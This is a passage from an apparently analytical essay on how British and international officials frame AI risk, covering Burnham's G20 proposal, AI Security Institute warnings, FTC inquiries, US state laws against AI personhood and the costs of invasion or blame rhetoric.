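- AI serves science and medicine, and developers keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

This is close to what the leaders had asked for in September, but the G20 includes both the United States and China. For anyone who thinks AI development is a suicide race, including both countries is the main advantage of Burnham's plan. Its main weakness is that G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so a country that signed one could still race in secret.

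Burnham's language was urgent but not apocalyptic. He spoke of a "tipping point" at which AI might build better AI without human direction, and of drawing "a line in the sand". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by the committee's Liam Byrne, records the prime minister adding that he didn't want to create a sense "that all is doom". He quoted a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute said that AI abilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though this remained "highly uncertain". The institute also wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, whereas the prime minister, in his published statement, described AI itself as advancing towards systems that could "build themselves".

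The difference in wording matches a difference in the measures. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them the institute's help with testing. The bill he promised to pass contains tougher fines, but it covers essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, along with data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. A water company that neglected its defences could therefore be fined for failing to stop an AI-assisted attack, while the AI's developer would only have been asked to act responsibly. Strengthening defences first makes sense, because fining the developer would not stop attackers who already have the tools. Burnham said that reports of AI-assisted attacks in November alone had outnumbered those of the previous six months. But a government that only strengthens defences is treating AI more as a natural hazard to prepare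 for than as a product whose maker is responsible for its safety.

### Measures that need a culprit

Some official measures make sense only if a particular party might be at fault. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an inquiry into AI companies. The inquiry fits the recklessness framing, whereas the suicide and invasion framings blame humanity or an alien, which the commission can't investigate. However, consumer protection law was designed for cheated customers, and an AI catastrophe might kill billions of people who had never bought anything from these companies.

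Several American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have passed laws that prevent AI from being a legal person. Idaho's law lists AI with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and Utah's list includes bodies of water and the weather. The legislators were evidently at least as concerned with campaigns for the rights of rivers as with superintelligence. Even so, these laws would stop a company from arguing that its AI should pay for the damage. A victim would have to pursue a person or a company instead, though the laws don't settle whether that is the user, the business that deployed the system or the developer.

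### What the language can cost

Talk of invasion can make force look like self-defence. Yudkowsky told governments to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests", because everyone would live or die together. But if all of humanity is on one side, a country that builds a forbidden data centre seems to have sided with the aliens, and bombing it seems to protect everyone, including its own citizens. Governments can launch such attacks without this language, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and a treaty without enforcement offers little protection. Still, people who accept the invasion framing may check the probabilities less carefully before they approve an airstrike.

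Blame creates a different problem, because governments need help from the people they might accuse. Burnham said that his warning drew on conversations with the leading companies, and that some people there had told him intervention was needed. The 1,171 employees who asked for ways to slow down would be useful allies to anyone trying to restrain their employers, but calling them too weird to reason with may put them off. Being polite to the companies also has limits. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would accept the new principles. Burnham answered by describing his conversations with them.

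The word "we" avoids both problems but leaves unclear who must act and whose wishes count. The leaders who signed the September call wrote that "industry, governments and society must act now", but they addressed their three requests to companies, governments and regional organisations and asked nothing of society. Burnham's first guardrail is that AI should do what "we" want, and a company whose AI obeyed only its chief executive could claim to meet it. Burnham would presumably reply that elected governments must decide, as he said in his statement, but some G20 members have unelected governments.
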